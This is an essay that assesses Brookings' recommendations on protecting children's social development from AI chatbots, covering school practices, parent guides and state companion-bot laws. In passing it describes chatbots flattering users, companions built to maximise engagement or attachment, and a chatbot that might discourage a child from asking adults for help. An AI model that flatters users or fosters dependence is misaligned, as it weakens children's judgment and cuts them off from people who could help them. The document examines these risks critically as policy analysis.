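Brookings suggests that companies design "antagonistic" AI, which would challenge and criticize its users, whereas current chatbots tend to flatter them. If a boy complained that his friends had left him out on purpose, such a chatbot might ask what else could explain it, or what his friends would say about it. Brookings hopes this would limit the harm to students' judgment, social skills and resilience.

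The idea comes from *Antagonistic AI* (2024) by Alice Cai, Ian Arawjo and Elena Glassman, who developed it partly through a workshop where participants invented fictional AI products. A workshop is a reasonable way to find design ideas, but it can't show that children benefit from them.

There is better evidence that companies can make chatbots less agreeable, as Anthropic has done with Claude. That evidence does not show whether using a less agreeable chatbot helps a child get better at disagreeing with people. A child can close the app when he dislikes the chatbot's questions, and he doesn't have to see it at school the next day as he would a classmate.

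A chatbot could also disagree too much. Suppose a girl says her coach humiliates her in front of the team. She may be right, and a chatbot trained to challenge her could talk her out of telling anyone. The chatbot should agree when the user is right, but that is hard to judge when it has heard only one side.

Children may also avoid a chatbot that challenges them. Winthrop made a similar point to the Center for Humane Technology about AI companies' study modes, which guide students instead of giving them answers. She compared these modes to broccoli and thinks companies are wrong to expect most students to choose them while the ordinary chatbot is available. Many adults also prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, so a less agreeable one would probably have to be the default for children. Even then, children could switch to another company's chatbot.

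### Sending children back to people

Brookings also wants chatbots to direct children to human help. It suggests that students help write the default settings, including time limits and prompts that send a learner to a person when a task becomes too difficult. Companies could enforce breaks and look for signs that a user is withdrawing from other people.

A difficulty threshold makes sense for schoolwork. A program could tell a student who has failed to solve an equation three times to ask the teacher or a classmate, which would restore one of the conversations that chatbots have replaced. But personal problems don't produce wrong answers that a program could count. A company would have to analyze a girl's private conversations over weeks or months to notice that she had stopped mentioning her friends. That fits poorly with Brookings' advice that schools choose products that collect only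 necessary data.

### What companies gain from children's time

Breaks and disagreement may both reduce how much people use a chatbot, so a company that profits from use has a reason to avoid them. Brookings asks investors and funders to stop rewarding time spent on a product. It cites an estimate that social media companies earned $11 billion in 2022 from advertising to children under 18. Such a company earns about the same from an hour of a teenager's time whether the teenager is learning to cook or learning about self-harm.

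According to Brookings, AI companions have the same problem as social media because their makers design them to maximize engagement. But not all of these makers earn money the way social media companies do. A company that charges a monthly subscription earns nothing extra from a second hour of conversation and has to pay for the computing, though it does profit when a user is too attached to cancel. Attachment may therefore be worth more to it than time spent talking, and a limit on minutes would leave the incentive to encourage attachment in place.

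In the Brookings report's most concrete example, a leader of an education technology company told the researchers that adding AI to its product had nearly halved the time teachers needed to generate administrative reports. The company's board criticized the resulting fall in engagement. Suppose a teacher used to spend an hour a week on the product, including 40 minutes on reports. Halving the report time would save her 20 minutes and cut her use of the product by a third.

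This is one person's account of an unnamed company, and the product had nothing to do with companionship. Still, it suggests that the incentive can penalize a real improvement, even in a business that serves schools. Seth Reynolds of the consultancy EY-Parthenon told Brookings that companies should also measure a product's impact. For social development, a company could measure, for instance, whether students ask each other for help more or less often after a school adopts the product, which is much harder than counting minutes.

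Schools can influence companies through what they buy, and Winthrop wants districts and states to pool their purchasing power and accept only products that are safe for children. Brookings tells parents that good educational tools limit overuse and don't act like a friend. A large district could write both conditions into its contracts, but these wouldn't cover a companion app that a child downloads at home, where much of the worrying use happens.

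### Time with people at school

Winthrop and her colleague Jon Valant want schools to keep the roughly seven hours a day that children spend there "as human as possible." They would allow some AI but want to protect time when students work face to face with each other and with adults, including on problems they have to solve together. Winthrop is also hesitant about giving every child a laptop in elementary school, and possibly in middle school, because children get around the blocks teachers set up.

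Several activities in the Brookings recommendations would give students practice that chatbots may take away. When students switch sides midway through a debate, they have to hear objections to their own view and then argue the other side. Younger children can act out a story together, with one playing a grandmother cooking at home. In Model United Nations, students represent countries and negotiate with each other.

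Civic projects introduce students to people outside their usual circle. Students might discuss a difficult local topic with neighbors or make art for the area. Brookings sees a limited role for AI in these projects, such as mapping the plants in a park or helping a student rehearse before presenting to neighbors and answering their questions in person.

Good evidence shows that schools can teach social skills, though it predates most children's use of chatbots. In *The state of evidence for social and emotional learning* (2023), Christina Cipriano and colleagues combined 424 studies of school programs from 53 countries, with more than half a million students. On average, students in the programs had better social and emotional skills and better relationships with their peers than students who weren't. The programs varied widely, so the result doesn't show that a debate or a civic project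 alone would have the same effect. It also can't show whether the programs would make up for social practice that a child misses by using a chatbot.

Brookings also supports limits on phones throughout the school day, so that students spend meals and breaks together. It makes an exception for lessons in schools with few resources, where a phone may be the only way to use the internet or learn about AI. A teacher there could have students use their phones for a science simulation and put them away before lunch.

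Studies of phone limits have had mixed results. In *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use* (2025), Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 1,227 students aged 12 to 15 at 30 schools in England. Students at schools with strict rules used their phones less during the school day but not overall, and their mental well-being was no better. The researchers compared the schools only once, so they could not rule out that strict schools had more problems to begin with.

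Sara Abrahamsson found more encouraging results in Norway, where middle schools banned phones in different years. In *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (2024), she reports that bullying fell after the bans and that girls sought less health care for psychological symptoms. Her study is better evidence of cause because she could follow schools before and after they changed their rules. Less bullying is a social benefit, but it doesn't show that children got better at settling arguments. Neither study was about chatbots, and a school phone ban doesn't affect how children use them at home at night.

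### Conversation at home

The parents Brookings interviewed said they had little support in dealing with AI. In response, Brookings began a series of short guides for parents of children aged 10 to 14. According to Brookings' *Tips for parents*, the series covers 10 core skills, including persistence through challenges.

Brookings' *Losing the human touch* (2026) is the guide most relevant to social development. It lists three warning signs: a child prefers AI friends to human ones, spends long periods talking to AI, or regularly goes to AI for emotional support while hesitating to share feelings with people. It suggests that parents ask how conversations with AI differ from those with real people, or play a free card game from the Rithm Project about AI and human connection. It also suggests spending time together with no agenda, such as cooking or watching sports.

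Winthrop advises parents to begin without judgment, because children know they may not be supposed to use AI and may hide it. She suggests asking whether a child's friends use it before asking about the child's own use. Another Brookings guide (2026) suggests asking whether AI will reduce how much help the child needs from teachers, parents or classmates, and whether that is good or bad. The question is useful because the answer isn't obvious. For example, a boy might say he no longer has to bother his mother about spelling, then realize he has also stopped telling her about school.

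One likely reason for displacement is that the child feels they have no one to turn to. A parent can change that by talking openly with the child and listening calmly. Taking the phone away in response to the warning signs may remove the chatbot but leave the child with the same reason for wanting it.

Brookings supports its advice by saying that children who have strong relationships with the adults in their lives are 12 times more likely to flourish. The figure comes from a 2019 study by Christina Bethell and colleagues, who analyzed a national survey of American parents. Parents who are close to their children may differ from others in many ways, and a flourishing child may be easier to be close to. The figure therefore doesn't show how much a family would gain by following the guide. Researchers could test this in a trial, for instance by giving the guide to a random half of the parents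 at several schools and asking the children six months later whom they talk to about problems.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Brookings recommends that governments impose a duty of care on technology companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It also proposes that governments consider studying AI products used by nearly all students the way they study medicines, with a series of trials and public labels for proven harms. American states have moved quickly to regulate companion chatbots, mostly through specific rules and without requiring trials first.

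By September 2026, 12 states had passed companion bot laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. North Carolina, which Brookings gives as an example of a state that forbids AI from creating emotional dependence, is not among the 12.

All 12 laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI, and to refer them to help if they show signs of suicidal thoughts. The first rule probably does little to prevent attachment, since even ELIZA's users knew they were confiding in a program. Referrals in a crisis could save lives, but they happen only once a child is already in serious trouble.

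Other rules are closer to Brookings' concerns. Ten of the 12 laws gave minors extra protection, and Tobey and colleagues report that these protections generally include reasonable measures against manipulation and dependency. A chatbot that discouraged a child from asking adults for help would break such a rule, and one that offered points for coming back might too. Many states also require tools that let parents manage screen time. Tobey and colleagues don't include excessive agreement among the common themes they identify, although it is the risk with the best experimental evidence.

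Connecticut is stricter. A company may not offer an AI companion to minors there if it could reasonably foresee that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions. Language models can produce almost anything in response to some request, so a cautious company might not offer companions to minors in the state at all.

Small details can determine whether a rule has any effect. California's first companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to show break reminders to users they know are minors at least every three hours of continuing conversation, so a teenager who talks to a chatbot for 100 minutes every evening would never see one.

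Most of the laws also apply only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Children can easily get past an age limit that relies on self-reported age. Bellwether's *Agency in the Algorithm* cites a 2026 study in which about one in five American children aged 10 to 12 used generative AI apps on their devices, despite the usual minimum age of 13.

California addressed this problem in a second law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. This means checking the ages of millions of adults or treating them as children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the bills Newsom signed also limit chatbot sessions.

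New York followed in October with a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. It prohibits 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Companies will have to offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that doesn't require government identification. New York's earlier law had no special protections for minors.

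It is too early to judge the effect of these laws on children's relationships. Most weren't in force by December 2026, and the earliest had applied for only about a year. The different starting dates could allow a comparison like Jain and Stemper's for mobile internet, but only if companies change their products state by state. If they adopt the strictest rules nationwide to save trouble, there will be no comparison group.

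### What companies have changed

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This was the most drastic change by a company, and it came before most of these laws. Character.AI first limited the conversations to two hours a day, then ended them in late November. This removed what is, in Winthrop's terms, a wide use, but teenagers could still use the characters for narrower ones, such as making stories and videos.

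If the limit worked as Brookings would hope, teenagers who had spent their evenings on Character.AI would spend some of that time with people. But they could also have moved to ChatGPT, another companion app or television. The company can count how many stopped talking to its characters, but researchers would have to ask them what they did instead. A teenager with few friends might also have lost a source of comfort without gaining anyone to talk to, so a study would need to look at lonely users separately.

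OpenAI took a milder step in September 2025 by introducing parental controls for ChatGPT. According to Brookings, parents can link their account to their child's, limit the child's time and receive an alert if the child may be at risk of self-harm. The controls work only if a parent knows that the child uses ChatGPT and has time to set them up, and a determined child can open a second account. Brookings objects that companies leave much of the work of keeping children safe to busy families.

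### What official guidance covers

Schools consult official guidance when they write their own AI rules, but much of it contains little about relationships. In *Socio-Emotional Learning in AI K-12 Guidance and Policy Documents*, Adeloju, McCaleb and colleagues analyzed 36 documents, most from American states, and recorded which social and emotional concerns each one mentioned.

| Concern | Documents out of 36 |
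|---|---|
| Vulnerability due to age, such as leaving decisions to AI | 32 |
| Manipulation by design | 32 |
| Isolation and displaced relationships | 15 |
| Treating AI as human | 13 |
| Emotional attachment to AI | 3 |

The two highest counts are for broad categories, so they are less reassuring than they look. "Manipulation" includes biased answers and children's difficulty telling fact from fiction. Only one document dealt with AI that makes it harder for students to control their attention or impulses. Of the 15 documents on isolation, only five mentioned reduced contact between classmates. One of the five, from the Colorado Education Initiative, warns that AI "cannot stand in for peer to peer exchange."

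Coverage across all guidance is probably even lower. Adeloju and colleagues started with 46 documents and excluded 10. Their criteria ruled out any document that didn't mention social and emotional learning. If all 10 were excluded for that reason, only 3 of the 46 documents (about 7%) mentioned attachment, and about a third mentioned isolation.

This neglect is partly excusable, because states write the guidance mainly for lessons and homework, and children mostly use companions elsewhere. But students also talk to chatbots about personal matters on school devices, and a teacher who learns of this will need advice. A short instruction, such as whom to tell and when to involve a parent, would be more useful than another general warning.

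One of the researchers, Punya Mishra, also belongs to the Brookings task force, so the analysis isn't entirely independent support for its concerns. In *Social-Emotional Learning & AI at LERN2026*, Mishra describes the subject as one of the most important and underexplored in the debate about AI in education. The counts are easy to check because the documents are public.

### Who should do what

According to the National Education Policy Center, Penuel found it unclear who should carry out the Brookings report's recommendations and objected that the report gives decision makers minimal guidance on how to evaluate or implement them.

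The recommendations document that Brookings published in March 2026 names who should act on each of its 12 recommendations. A table assigns leading and supporting roles among eight groups: governments, education funders, technology companies, education systems, civil society organizations, families and communities, researchers, and students. Seven recommendations have one leader and the other five have two.

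However, the groups are very broad. "Education systems" could mean a national ministry, a district or a single principal, and Brookings says roles may vary by country. It describes most actions as things a group "can" do, without deadlines or consequences for inaction. When two groups lead a recommendation, each can wait for the other to act.

Penuel's objection about choosing between the recommendations is still valid. Brookings asks readers to commit to at least one recommendation and preferably several, but it doesn't rank them by cost or likely benefit. For example, the report describes teacher training and a year of civic projects well, but it doesn't help a superintendent who can afford only one of them decide which to fund.

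Without trials, Brookings had little basis for ranking the measures by how well they work. But it does suggest favoring "no regret" actions, a principle it applies mainly to school technology. These are actions worth taking even if the feared harm never happens, such as checking what data every product in a school collects. Debates, phone-free lunches and unhurried family meals are easy to recommend by this standard, because children would probably benefit from them even if chatbots turned out to be harmless. Taking an AI companion away from a teenager who has nobody else to talk to doesn't meet the standard and calls for more care.
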